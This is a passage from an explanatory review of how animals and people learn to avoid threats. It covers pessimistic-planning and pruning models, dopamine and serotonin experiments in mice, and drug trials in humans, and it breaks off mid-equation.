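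Faulty exploration may matter in human anxiety too. The psychiatry researcher Vanessa Brown notes that laboratory studies have not consistently found stronger fear learning in anxious people, although a simple theory of excessive learning predicts it.

### Behavioural inhibition

The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed that the brain has a behavioural inhibition system, and revised the theory with Neil McNaughton in 2000. In the revised version, a separate fear system deals with threats that an animal only needs to get away from, by fighting, fleeing or freezing. The behavioural inhibition system responds to conflicts between goals, as when a hungry rat smells a cat near its food. It interrupts what the rat is doing, makes the rat more alert, gives the threat more weight and prompts cautious investigation.

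The two systems differ mainly in direction, since fear moves an animal away from danger and anxiety helps it decide whether to enter a dangerous place. A well-functioning inhibition system could therefore counteract the hot stove effect by letting the animal investigate cautiously and learn whether the danger remains. An overactive one could cause excessive avoidance if it gave the threat so much weight that the animal stayed away before learning anything.

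Much of the evidence comes from anti-anxiety drugs. Krypotos and colleagues describe a raised maze with one walled arm and two open arms, which rats find frightening. With experience, rats hesitate to leave the walled arm and run back to it if an experimenter places them in an open one. Drugs such as diazepam reduce the hesitation but not the running, as the theory predicts. A drug that can trigger panic in people makes rats run more readily. However, Gray developed the theory partly from the effects of anti-anxiety drugs, so these results are only a partly independent test. Serotonin also supports the idea of two systems because it strengthens the hesitation but weakens the escape, which is hard to explain if serotonin simply signals punishment.

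Gray also expected differences in this system to explain why some people are more sensitive to punishment than others. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a computer game in which 135 people clicked on two planets to earn points. Clicking one planet sometimes summoned a spaceship that took a fifth of their points. 43 players learned to favour the safe planet. The other 92 disliked the losses just as much, and also slowed down when the ship appeared, but did not learn that their own clicks summoned it. Differences in behavioural inhibition and anxiety did not explain why some players learned this and others didn't. The result counts against inhibition as a general explanation of punishment sensitivity, but the study didn't test whether an overactive system prolongs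 avoidance once a danger has gone.

### Pessimism about one's own future choices

An agent can also avoid too much because of how it plans. In most situations, a distant danger should matter little to an agent that can avoid it later. For example, a person who can cross at the lights doesn't need to stay indoors to avoid traffic. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) propose that anxious people lack confidence that they will avoid the danger later.

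Their model gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a value $Q_w(s,a)$:

$$Q_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[w \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') + (1-w)\min_{a'} Q_w(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate outcome and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The first term in the brackets is the value of the best action available in $s'$, and the second is the value of the worst. The weight $w$ ranges from 1, where the agent expects always to choose the best action, to 0, where it expects always to choose the worst.

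Suppose a room has one exit to food worth 10 and another to a predator worth −20, with no discounting. A confident agent values the room at 10. With $w$ at 0.5, the value falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. Whenever $w$ is below 0.8, the agent would choose a safe path worth 4 and never enter the room. Yet the belief behind this choice is false, because the agent would always take the exit to the food if it entered.

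The same calculation lowers the value of every place that leads to the room, so fear spreads far from its source. In Zorowitz and colleagues' simulated grids, pessimistic agents took long detours around a harmful square. Some came to expect no reward at all and stopped moving, which Zorowitz and colleagues compare to the way anxiety can lead to depression. Correcting the false belief may not relieve the fear quickly, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to revise its values for all the affected places.

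Some human evidence suggests that avoidance depends on expectations about later choices. In a game in which players collected points as a predator approached, more anxious players fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. Only the slow predators left players time to decide later whether to flee. This evidence does not show which belief is responsible because, as Zorowitz and colleagues acknowledge, distrust of the environment could have the same effect as distrust of oneself. They also note that pessimism can be useful when a mistake would be catastrophic, and engineers sometimes build it in.

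An agent with accurate beliefs may also avoid a path because it cares more about bad outcomes. Mahajan and Seymour review models that maximise the average of only the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In the worst half of trips on the risky path, there are two shocks for every three trips without one, and the average payoff is 2. An agent that judged paths by their worst half would prefer the safe path even if it knew the odds exactly. More experience would change its choice only if the odds themselves improved.

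### Pruning plans at a loss

Planning can preserve avoidance even in an agent with an accurate model of its environment. A plan of eight moves with two options at each has 256 possible sequences, too many for a person to examine. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people shorten the search by pruning, which means abandoning a sequence when they imagine a large loss.

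In one experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen, gaining or losing a fixed sum with each move. The largest gain was 140. The largest loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the 140 group, there was always an equally good route that avoided the largest loss, so pruning routes that included it did not reduce winnings. In the other groups, the best route sometimes included the largest loss.

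Huys and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to stop searching after a large loss and after any other move. Of the 46 people, 40 were more likely to stop after a large loss. The groups did this to a similar extent, even though it cost some of them money. For example, a plan that loses 70 and then gains 140 is worth 70, but a planner that stops at the loss 60% of the time will value it at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 on average, so the plan looks bad.

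Huys and colleagues regard pruning as a Pavlovian response that inhibits thought instead of movement. People weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but models that allowed for this still had to include pruning to fit the choices. Pruning was also stronger in volunteers with more symptoms of mild depression, though not in those with higher neuroticism, a personality trait linked to depression.

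Zorowitz and colleagues offer a different interpretation, in which a pessimistic planner might look beyond the loss but expect to miss the gain that follows. They suggest testing this by changing only what comes after the loss. A larger later gain should make no difference to people who prune, because they stop planning at the loss, but it should make pessimists more willing to accept the loss. The distinction matters for persistence because news that a place beyond the loss has improved cannot influence people who prune.

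### Which explanations need a separate aversive system

Most of these explanations work with one scale of value. Two-factor theory has two parts, but they are learning about cues and learning about actions, rather than reward and punishment.

| Explanation | What the learner needs | What could end the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor theory as an actor and a critic | One critic that can hold negative values, and a separate actor | Trying another response and finding that it pays better |
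| Hot stove effect | One running average per option | Further visits to the avoided option |
| Behavioural inhibition | Separate systems for approach, fear and conflict | Investigation that resolves the conflict |
| Pessimistic evaluation | One scale of value and a false belief about later choices | A corrected belief, then relearning |
| Pruning | One scale of value and a special response to large losses | Planning past the loss |

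Of the theories in the table, only behavioural inhibition theory requires a separate aversive system, though the fear-bias model of Mahajan and colleagues also has one. Konorski's explanation of safety signals relies on opposed systems too, but a positive prediction error can make safety rewarding without them.

A separate punishment estimate could still make avoidance last longer if it fades slowly. Suppose a split learner expects a reward of 10 and a punishment of 20 on the risky path, and the shocks have stopped. The path becomes attractive again when the expected punishment falls below 6. This takes 12 visits if each visit reduces the estimate by 10%, and 24 if each reduces it by 5%. A single-signal learner can have a similar fault if it learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones, as Mahajan and Seymour report in risk-averse people. In either design, a learner that always takes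 the better-looking path never makes these visits, so it keeps avoiding the risky path.

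## Recordings and manipulations in animals

Until recently, researchers could not control dopamine and serotonin at the same time in one part of the brain, so they could not directly test whether the two oppose each other. New tools make this test possible. Fluorescent sensors let researchers follow the release of either chemical through an optical fibre. In optogenetics, researchers add light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons and then excite or silence them with light.

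### Serotonin as a brake on reward learning

In *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, Cardozo Pinto and colleagues (2025) engineered mice so that they could record and control both the dopamine and serotonin systems. They focused on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation, because fibres from both systems reach it. When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine release there rose and serotonin release fell, according to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*.

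The researchers then trained the mice to associate a tone and a flashing light with a sweet reward. During this training they used light to dampen the dopamine neurons, stimulate the serotonin neurons, or do both. Either change alone weakened learning, and the two together prevented it. Weiler's *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning* describes another test, in which mice received a boost of dopamine, a dip in serotonin, or both in different parts of a box. The mice gathered where they received both.

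Mice with both signals blunted also drank less of the sugar water, so another possible cause of their failure to learn is that they found the reward less pleasant and had less to learn from.

Dayan, who co-wrote the 2002 opponent theory, told The Transmitter that the results partly reproduce it. The rise in dopamine and fall in serotonin resemble what the theory predicts for an unexpectedly good outcome. But the mice learned only about a reward, so the task could not test the theory's main claim about fast serotonin signals, which is that they encode unexpected punishment.

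A brake on reward learning is different from a system that learns about punishment. On the risky path, an agent with a brake might take longer to expect the reward, or might come to expect 8 instead of 10, but it would still learn nothing about the shock. A punishment learner would hold a separate estimate of the average punishment, 4, and would keep it even if the agent stopped learning about rewards.

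### Where the two signals meet

Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons on which dopamine and serotonin have opposite effects (*Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons to regulate cocaine reward*). Serotonin is harder to study than dopamine because it acts on 14 receptors rather than five (Harvard MCB's *Study Reveals Neural Circuit Behind the Brain's Dopamine–Serotonin "Gas–Brake" System for Reward*). Some serotonin receptors excite a neuron and others inhibit it. The team mapped these receptors across the striatum and found that D2 neurons carry more of certain excitatory types than D1 neurons do.

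The researchers then applied each chemical to slices of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine made D1 neurons fire more and D2 neurons fire less. Serotonin made D2 neurons fire more and had no significant effect on D1 neurons. Drugs that block two of the excitatory receptors, 2A and 2C, abolished this effect. Neurons in such slices are normally silent, so the researchers had to add another drug to make them fire. But results from living mice were consistent with those from the slices. An infusion of the antidepressant escitalopram, which raised serotonin strongly and dopamine only modestly, shifted a chemical marker of recent activity from D1 neurons towards D2 neurons.

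Cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin, so the researchers used it to test whether the brake affects behaviour. They used gene editing to disable the 2C receptor in either D1 or D2 neurons, then measured how strongly mice came to prefer a place where they had received a low dose of cocaine. Disabling the receptor strengthened the preference in D2 neurons but made no difference in D1 neurons, which suggests that serotonin normally limits cocaine's rewarding effect by exciting D2 neurons.

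This result suggests a possible role for serotonin in the opponent actor model of Collins and Frank, in which $N$, the weight for D2 neurons, counts against an action. In the earlier example, with dopamine balanced, the model chose the risky path 57% of the time. Suppose serotonin increases the effect of $N$ by 50% and leaves $G$ unchanged. The risky path's score falls from 1 to 0 (3 − 1.5 × 2) and the safe path's from 0.7 to 0.3 (1.5 − 1.5 × 0.8), so the model now chooses the risky path 43% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about shocks.

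Dopamine and serotonin may not oppose each other elsewhere in the brain. Robert Malenka, who led the 2025 study, told The Transmitter that he did not believe his team had found a general principle. The neuroscientist Ilana Witten pointed out that serotonin reduces bursts of firing in the lateral habenula, a region that suppresses dopamine activity, so serotonin there should increase dopamine activity. Even within the nucleus accumbens, unpleasant events lower dopamine in most areas but raise it in parts of the medial shell. Dayan suggested studying how dopamine and serotonin interact under those conditions.

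Recordings from a neighbouring part of the striatum show a different pattern. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* found that serotonin release in the dorsomedial striatum began to rise about two seconds before mice consumed a reward, and rose further for more valuable rewards. *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo-striaterminalis circuits* examined two connected regions involved in fear and anxiety. Activating serotonin fibres during a stimulus could sharpen or disrupt the neurons' distinction between good and bad, depending on which region the fibres supplied.

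### Serotonin neurons respond to good and bad surprises

In an analysis of 23 serotonin neurons in mice, Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida found that the neurons fired most, on average, to a cue for reward, less to a neutral cue and least to a cue for punishment (2015, *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*). If serotonin were the brain's punishment signal, these neurons should have fired more to the punishment cue than to the reward cue.

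Matias and colleagues (2017), in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, tested what happens when predictions suddenly fail. Mice spent about two weeks learning that four odours led, respectively, to a large drop of water, a small drop, nothing, and a mild puff of air to the eye. The researchers then swapped the outcomes of the large-drop and air-puff odours, and those of the small-drop and nothing odours. The table compares the responses after the swap with the serotonin signals that the 2002 theory predicts.

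| Event | Dopamine neurons | Serotonin neurons | Fast serotonin signal in the 2002 theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop of water after an odour that used to predict an air puff | Fired more | Fired more | Small dip |
| Nothing after an odour that used to predict water | Fired less | Fired more | Burst |
| Air puff after an odour that used to predict a large drop of water | Fired slightly less | Responded no more than to a familiar air puff | Large burst |

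The activity of dopamine neurons followed the prediction error $\delta$, much as in the standard theory. When water was delivered or omitted, the activity of serotonin neurons was closer to the error's absolute value, $|\delta|$, which measures surprise. An animal could use such a signal to learn faster when its predictions stop working, but it could not tell from the signal alone whether things had become better or worse.

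The air puffs fit neither account well. Replacing expected water with an air puff is the worst surprise in the experiment, yet serotonin neurons responded no more strongly than they had to the same puff before the swap. The mice did not blink in advance, so they may never have learned which odour predicted the puff, in which case every puff was a surprise. Matias and colleagues also suggest that the neurons may respond to events that the animal cannot control. The mice could decide whether to lick up the water, but with their heads fixed they could not escape the puff. If so, giving them an escape should reduce the response.

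In a separate experiment, Matias and colleagues tested whether serotonin neurons matter for changing behaviour. They used a drug to silence these neurons in mice while swapping the odours that led to water with those that led to nothing. The treated mice took longer to stop licking for water that no longer came, but learned about newly rewarded odours at the normal speed. Serotonin therefore seems to help animals give up an action that no longer brings a reward, which is different from learning that an action causes harm.

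### Opponency from one value at two speeds

Once the mice had learned the new outcomes, dopamine and serotonin neurons responded similarly to the odours, both firing more when an odour predicted more water. But serotonin responses took much longer than dopamine responses to change after the swap. If dopamine promotes action and serotonin restrains it, the two signals might be expected to cancel out once both have adjusted, but the difference in speed can create a temporary opposition, as a simple calculation illustrates.

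Suppose the dopamine and serotonin signals both track the value of an odour, with a learning rate of 0.1 for dopamine and 0.02 for serotonin. The value then either drops from 10 to 0 or rises from 0 to 10.

| Trials since the change | Dopamine minus serotonin after a drop | Dopamine minus serotonin after a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5 − 8.2 = −4.7 | 6.5 − 1.8 = 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.0 − 1.3 = −1.3 | 10.0 − 8.7 = 1.3 |

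The balance favours restraint after bad news and action after good news. Matias and colleagues compare this to Solomon and Corbit's opponent processes, where the slower process outlasts the faster one. The calculation needs only one scale of value and no separate store of punishments, so opposing signals in the brain are weak evidence for a split learner.

The serotonin signal may be too slow to explain the behaviour fully. Mice whose serotonin responses changed faster also stopped licking sooner, but the serotonin responses took about eight times as long to change as the licking did. The researchers suggest that serotonin may continue to suppress other, hidden movements or help the new learning last. The dopamine recordings came from only three mice, compared with eight for serotonin.

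### A prospective code for value

Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025) propose in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system* that all these responses come from one quantity, the animal's estimate of future reward. Their theory starts from adaptation, a physical property of serotonin neurons. When a neuron's input rises and stays high, its firing jumps and then settles back. Its firing therefore reflects both the estimated value and how fast that estimate is changing.

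An earlier version of the work, Harkin, Grossman and colleagues' *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, gives the firing rate as:

$$f_t = \left[(1+A)\,v_t - A\,u_t\right]^+$$

Here $v_t$ is the value at time $t$, $u_t$ is a running average of recent activity and $A$ sets the strength of adaptation. As in the 2002 equations, the plus sign turns negative results into zero.

The equation explains how a neuron that encodes value can fire in response to a punishment. Suppose $A$ is 1 and the value is 2 at rest, which gives the neuron a background firing rate. A punishment briefly lowers the value to 1.

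| Moment | Value | Running average | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The value drops | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Just before the punishment ends | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| The punishment ends | 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Some time later | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The burst comes when the punishment ends, because the value then rises again while the running average is still low. If the punishment is as brief as an air puff, a researcher could easily mistake this burst for a response to the punishment itself. Harkin and colleagues note that the recorded response does come at the end of a punishment.

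The theory also explains why surprise increases the response to rewards but not to punishments. A cue that announces water makes the value jump, so the neuron fires at the cue and has partly adapted by the time the water arrives. Without a cue, the value jumps when the water arrives, and the response to the water is larger. The response to a punishment depends on how suddenly the punishment ends, which a warning does not change. Harkin and colleagues list seven main features of serotonin recordings. By their own count, their theory accounts for all seven, and the theory of serotonin as dopamine's opponent accounts for two.

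In the nucleus accumbens, this finding may be compatible with the fall in serotonin that Cardozo Pinto and colleagues saw during reward. The same equation predicts a dip while an animal consumes a reward, because less reward is then left to look forward to. A stricter test would be to measure serotonin when a cue first signals the reward, since it should rise then if the fibres there carry the value code.

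If Harkin and colleagues are right, serotonin neurons combine good and bad outcomes on a single scale, as the critic of a single-signal learner does. Harkin describes their signal as a best guess about the near future together with how quickly that guess is improving, but the team has yet to work out what the rest of the brain does with it (McFadden, *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains*).

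A follow-up from the same group, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, looked for the value code in single neurons, using recordings from mice whose chance of getting water changed from time to time. It concludes that serotonin neurons average rewards over about 100 trials, or 10 to 20 minutes, though individual neurons range from roughly 30 to 300 trials. The journal eLife's assessment calls the support for the conclusions "incomplete".

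The main difficulty is that a mouse becomes less thirsty as it drinks, so a slow decline in firing over a long session could reflect either a falling estimate of reward or a falling need for water. The model of thirst was also crude, since it assumed that every drink reduces thirst by the same amount. The study measured firing between trials but licking during the cues, which makes it hard to link the neurons to behaviour. Licking had a component that changed as slowly as the firing did, but this component fitted thirst better than value. One reviewer added that mice might lick less because licking is tiring, and another noted that only a few neurons clearly responded to value. These criticisms weaken the claim that individual serotonin neurons keep a long-term record of how rewarding the surroundings are, though they do not refute the broader theory.

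### Mice and the monster

The best evidence for a specialised threat system comes from within the dopamine system. Dopamine neurons that send fibres to the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, respond to new and intense stimuli, such as loud sounds, but not reliably to reward. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas et al., 2018) reports that removing these neurons made mice worse at avoiding unpleasant stimuli, although they still reacted normally to an air puff at first and still chose sensibly between rewards.

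*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian et al., 2025) studied the same neurons in a more natural setting. A thirsty mouse waited in a shelter until a door opened, and could then cross an arena to reach water. In some sessions, a large unfamiliar object, the "monster", stood at the far end. When the mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter, but it never hurt the mouse.

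Every mouse crossed the line on the first trial, and most then fled without reaching the water. Over the rest of the first day, they increasingly turned back before the line because they had learned to predict the charge from the sight of the monster. Mice that had seen the monster charge avoided even a motionless one on most later trials. Those that had only seen it motionless were much less wary.

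Over the following days the mice reached the water more often, but they still seemed to expect the threat. After crossing the line they ran home faster than in sessions without the monster, and this did not change as they became more successful. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice had overcome the threat without unlearning it. Running home quickly is an indirect sign of what a mouse expects and might have become a habit, but the result resembles the extinguished responses that return without further training.

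Dopamine in the tail rose in response to the monster's charge but not to water. In the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, dopamine responded strongly to water but showed no clear response to the charge. A bigger monster produced more dopamine in the tail and more avoidance. Mice with stronger dopamine responses avoided the monster more. The responses faded over the sessions as the mice grew bolder.

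Removing the dopamine supply to the tail reduced avoidance. Six mice without this supply reached the water from their first trial with the monster. They still ran home as fast as other mice, so they had noticed the threat, and they collected water normally when there was no monster. A drug that raised dopamine in the tail had the opposite effect. It made mice avoid a small monster that most mice ignored, and it made them slower to overcome their fear of a big one.

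### D1 and D2 neurons change roles between regions

In the tail of the striatum, D1 neurons promoted avoidance, whereas the usual view of the striatum links them to approach and D2 neurons to holding back. Mice without these D1 neurons avoided the monster less from the start. Mice without D2 neurons avoided it about as much as normal mice on the first day, but did not come to avoid it less on later days. D2 neurons were therefore important for overcoming the threat, though mice could learn it without them.

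Removing D2 neurons increased avoidance, which suggests that D1 and D2 neurons compete and that the balance between them sets how strongly the threat affects behaviour. If the two groups worked together, with D1 neurons promoting one response and D2 neurons suppressing the alternatives, removing D2 neurons should have made avoidance less effective.

Dopamine shifts this balance towards avoidance. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues restored avoidance in mice that had lost dopamine in the tail by giving them either a drug that imitates dopamine at D1 receptors or one that imitates it at D2 receptors. With a high dose of the D2 drug, however, the mice did not grow bolder over the following days, so dopamine may have to decrease at D2 neurons before an animal can overcome a threat. Stimulating the dopamine fibres also strengthened the response of D1 neurons to a striking new stimulus, and the effect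 lasted until the next day.

In another part of the striatum, D2 neurons have the opposite effect. *Striatopallidal neurons control avoidance behavior in exploratory tasks* tested mice in an open box and on a raised circular track, both with exposed areas that mice tend to avoid. Stimulating D2 neurons in the dorsomedial striatum increased this avoidance, and inhibiting them reduced it. Different parts of the striatum may therefore use the same pair of opponents for different purposes, such as weighing a reward in one part and a threat in another.

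The mice without D2 neurons in the tail of the striatum show how excessive avoidance could arise in such an arrangement. The monster did no harm, and normal mice gradually learned to get past it. Mice without these neurons could still predict the threat but apparently could not disregard the prediction. A learner with a lasting memory of danger may need a separate way to override it.

The signal in the tail is also a poor measure of harm. It responds to size, loudness and novelty, and a quiet hazard that a mouse had never met might produce little response. But it lets an animal become cautious before anything has hurt it, which a system that learns only from pain cannot do.

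### Dopamine's part in both reward and avoidance

The rest of the dopamine system is less specialised. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* reviews decades of work in which animals that had lost their midbrain dopamine neurons failed to learn to avoid a shock. The animals could still escape a shock once it had begun, so they could feel it and move, but they had trouble acting in advance. L-dopa, a drug that restores dopamine, reversed the problem. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens alone disrupted avoidance that animals had already learned.

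Green and colleagues (2026) similarly found that removing dopamine neurons from a reward area impaired avoidance as well as the pursuit of reward. This is hard to explain if reward and punishment learning are wholly separate, but it fits Boureau and Dayan's proposal that safety counts as a reward when an animal expects a shock.

Recordings support the same idea. In *A Transient Dopamine Signal Represents Avoidance Value and Causally Influences the Demand to Avoid*, animals received a safety signal after avoiding a footshock or escaping from one. During the signal, dopamine varied with how much work it took to avoid the shock, but only if the animal had avoided it rather than escaped. The review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* reports that dopamine rises in overlapping regions when avoidance and rewards turn out better than expected.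 It also suggests that in some disorders avoidance keeps producing relief long after the threat has gone, which would strengthen the habit. In the simple actor–critic model, by contrast, the relief fades as the animal comes to expect safety.

D1 and D2 neurons in the reward system may also represent different parts of the range of possible rewards. A path that always gives 6 has the same average as the risky path, which gives either 10 or −10, so an agent that stores only averages cannot tell them apart. Lowet and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, varied the average and the spread of rewards independently while recording from the striatum of mice. The neurons encoded both, with D1 neurons mainly representing the upper end of the range and D2 neurons the lower end. Removing the dopamine supply disrupted the representation of the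 spread but not the average.

An agent with this information could judge a path by its worst outcomes. But the low end of a range of rewards is still a small reward, not an injury. The result shows that opponent neurons can represent risk within reward learning. It does not show whether D2 neurons would represent a rare shock in the same way.

### What recording, ablation and stimulation can show

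Recordings show when neurons are active but not whether that activity has an effect. D1 and D2 neurons in the tail were active at largely the same times, so a recording alone might have suggested that they did the same job. Recordings through an optical fibre also pool the activity of many neurons, so Matias and colleagues could not tell whether the same serotonin neurons responded to missing water and to air puffs. Recordings of single neurons elsewhere suggest that rewards and unpleasant events can excite the same cells.

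Destroying a chosen group of neurons (ablation) can show that behaviour depends on them, but it removes all their functions at once. Dopamine neurons that supply the tail may also release another transmitter, glutamate, so Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues bred mice whose dopamine neurons lacked a protein needed to release it. These mice avoided the monster as usual, so dopamine is more likely than glutamate to cause the avoidance. Silencing neurons temporarily does less damage, but its timing can be imprecise. The drug that Matias and colleagues used worked over tens of minutes, so they could not separate the serotonin response to a cue from the response to the outcome a few seconds later.

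Stimulating neurons shows what they can cause, provided the stimulation resembles their natural activity. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether stimulating serotonin neurons is rewarding or aversive. In *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement*, mice of one genetic line worked to stimulate their own serotonin neurons, but mice of another line did not. Earlier results for both lines had also been inconsistent. The stimulation may be rewarding because it excites dopamine neurons, in which case it would be weak evidence about what serotonin itself does in the nucleus accumbens.

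The light used to stimulate neurons can also mislead researchers. In *Striatal dopamine and serotonin release operate largely in parallel with limited, asymmetric crosstalk*, stimulating dopamine neurons had no effect on serotonin release in the striatum, while stimulating serotonin neurons produced a faint dopamine response in time with the flashes. A reviewer objected that the mice might have been responding to the sight of the light, since the experiment had no control group whose neurons were insensitive to it. This objection applies less to the absence of a serotonin response, which suggests that dopamine does not directly control serotonin release and that the two may oppose each other mainly through their effects on the neurons that receive both.

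### How separate the systems are

The most informative comparison is between interventions that affect reward seeking, avoidance or both.

| Intervention | Reward seeking | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dopamine from the tail of the striatum | Normal without the monster | Weaker |
| Removing dopamine neurons from a reward area | Weaker | Weaker |
| Disabling the 2C receptor in D2 neurons of the nucleus accumbens | Stronger preference for cocaine | Not tested |
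| Silencing serotonin neurons | Continues for longer after the reward has gone | Not tested |

The first row shows that avoidance can be impaired while reward seeking remains normal. Showing that the two are fully separate would also require an intervention that weakens reward seeking and leaves avoidance intact, and none of these experiments provides one. The serotonin experiments cannot fill this gap because they changed reward seeking without testing whether the animals could still learn to avoid harm.

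Brains therefore appear to have a partly separate system for detecting and predicting threats, but learning how to respond to one uses the same dopamine that supports reward learning. An artificial agent built this way would keep its own estimate of danger but treat reaching safety as a kind of reward. Most of the evidence comes from mice in tasks that lasted a few days, and the threats were mild, such as an air puff or a noisy object.

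## Drug trials and clinical studies in people

Researchers can give healthy volunteers drugs that raise or lower dopamine or serotonin throughout the brain, but they cannot silence chosen neurons. Many of these drug trials measure learning from both reward and punishment, unlike the serotonin experiments in mice. If dopamine drugs changed only reward learning and serotonin drugs changed only punishment learning, the two kinds of learning would probably depend on partly separate systems.

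### The combined drug trials

Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, combined 68 studies of dopamine and 39 of serotonin, all in healthy adults. The studies used different tasks and scores, so the team converted each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD). This divides the gap between the drug and placebo averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

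$$\text{SMD} = \frac{M_{\text{drug}} - M_{\text{placebo}}}{SD}$$

Suppose people on placebo choose the better option on 70% of trials, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With an SMD of 0.26, people on the drug would average 72.6%. A random person on the drug would outscore a random person on placebo about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing.

The table gives the main results with 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

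| Measure | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| All reward measures | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.02 (−0.33 to 0.36) |
| All punishment measures | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.13) | 0.22 (−0.04 to 0.49) |
| Learning from reward, or sensitivity to it | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Learning from punishment, or sensitivity to it | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Speed or effort in pursuing reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | No clear effect |
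| Discounting of rewards that take time or effort | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |

The two rows on learning appear to show the separation that the animal experiments could not establish. Other rows fit Cools and colleagues' proposals, which link tonic dopamine to working faster and tonic serotonin to patience. Discounting means valuing a reward less because it takes time or effort to get, so the negative numbers mean both chemicals made people more willing to wait or work.

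However, finding an effect for one chemical and no clear effect for the other does not establish that the two differ. Across all punishment measures, the estimated effects of serotonin and dopamine are 0.28 apart. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.61, which includes zero. Mkrtchian and colleagues found too few trials comparing the chemicals directly to settle the question.

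The results also depend on how the team combined drugs with opposite effects. If a drug that blocks dopamine made people work less vigorously, the team counted this as evidence that raising dopamine makes them work more vigorously. This assumes that raising and lowering a chemical have equal and opposite effects. Some low doses act mainly on the receptors through which dopamine neurons limit their own release, so a low dose of a blocking drug may raise dopamine, and the team coded such trials as raising it. When they instead coded every drug by its usual action, the effect on reward learning became negligible, but the effect on vigour remained.

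Most of the serotonin trials used a special diet to lower serotonin, so they are only indirect evidence about what raising it does. Serotonin's effects on reward learning and on punishment measures as a whole varied widely between studies. Removing outliers raised the overall punishment effect from 0.22 to 0.32, and its interval no longer included zero. Many trials had a high risk of bias in how researchers assigned people to drug or placebo. The dopamine results on reward showed signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

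The main analysis found no clear effect of serotonin on aversive Pavlovian responses, such as slowing down when a cue predicts a loss, but it excluded three trials that lacked the necessary statistics. In an analysis of only the six trials in which the same people took both drug and placebo, serotonin strengthened these responses by 0.36 (0.20 to 0.53). Dopamine had no clear effect.

Even a reliable effect on learning would not explain how these drugs help patients. Lan and Browning describe a trial in which depressed people improved over six weeks on pramipexole, a drug that imitates dopamine, but their reward learning did not change. The trial had no placebo group, so the drug may not have caused the improvement.

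### Acting and holding back

Boureau and Dayan had recommended experiments that vary the outcome and the required response independently. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013) describes one with 90 volunteers. A third took levodopa (L-dopa) to raise dopamine. Another third took citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin, and the rest took a placebo.

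Each trial began with one of four abstract pictures, followed by a circle on one side of the screen. Volunteers could press a button to show which side the circle was on, or do nothing. For two of the pictures, the right response could win £1, and for the other two it could prevent a loss of £1. Within each pair, one picture required a press and the other required holding back. Volunteers had to learn the right responses by trial and error, because the right response brought the better outcome only 80% of the time, and the wrong response brought it 20% of the time.

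| Correct responses | Placebo | Levodopa | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 95.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 77.6% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| Hold back to win | 53.6% | 64.8% | 42.8% |
| Hold back to avoid a loss | 85.6% | 77.3% | 75.4% |

The placebo group had the usual Pavlovian bias towards acting for rewards and holding back when faced with losses, and levodopa weakened this bias. Citalopram made people press more often whether they stood to win or lose, which improved their performance when they had to press and worsened it when they had to hold back.

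Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted a model that separates these two effects. The model gives each response a score, and the response with the higher score is more likely:

$$w(\text{press}) = Q(\text{press}) + b + \pi V \qquad w(\text{hold back}) = Q(\text{hold back})$$

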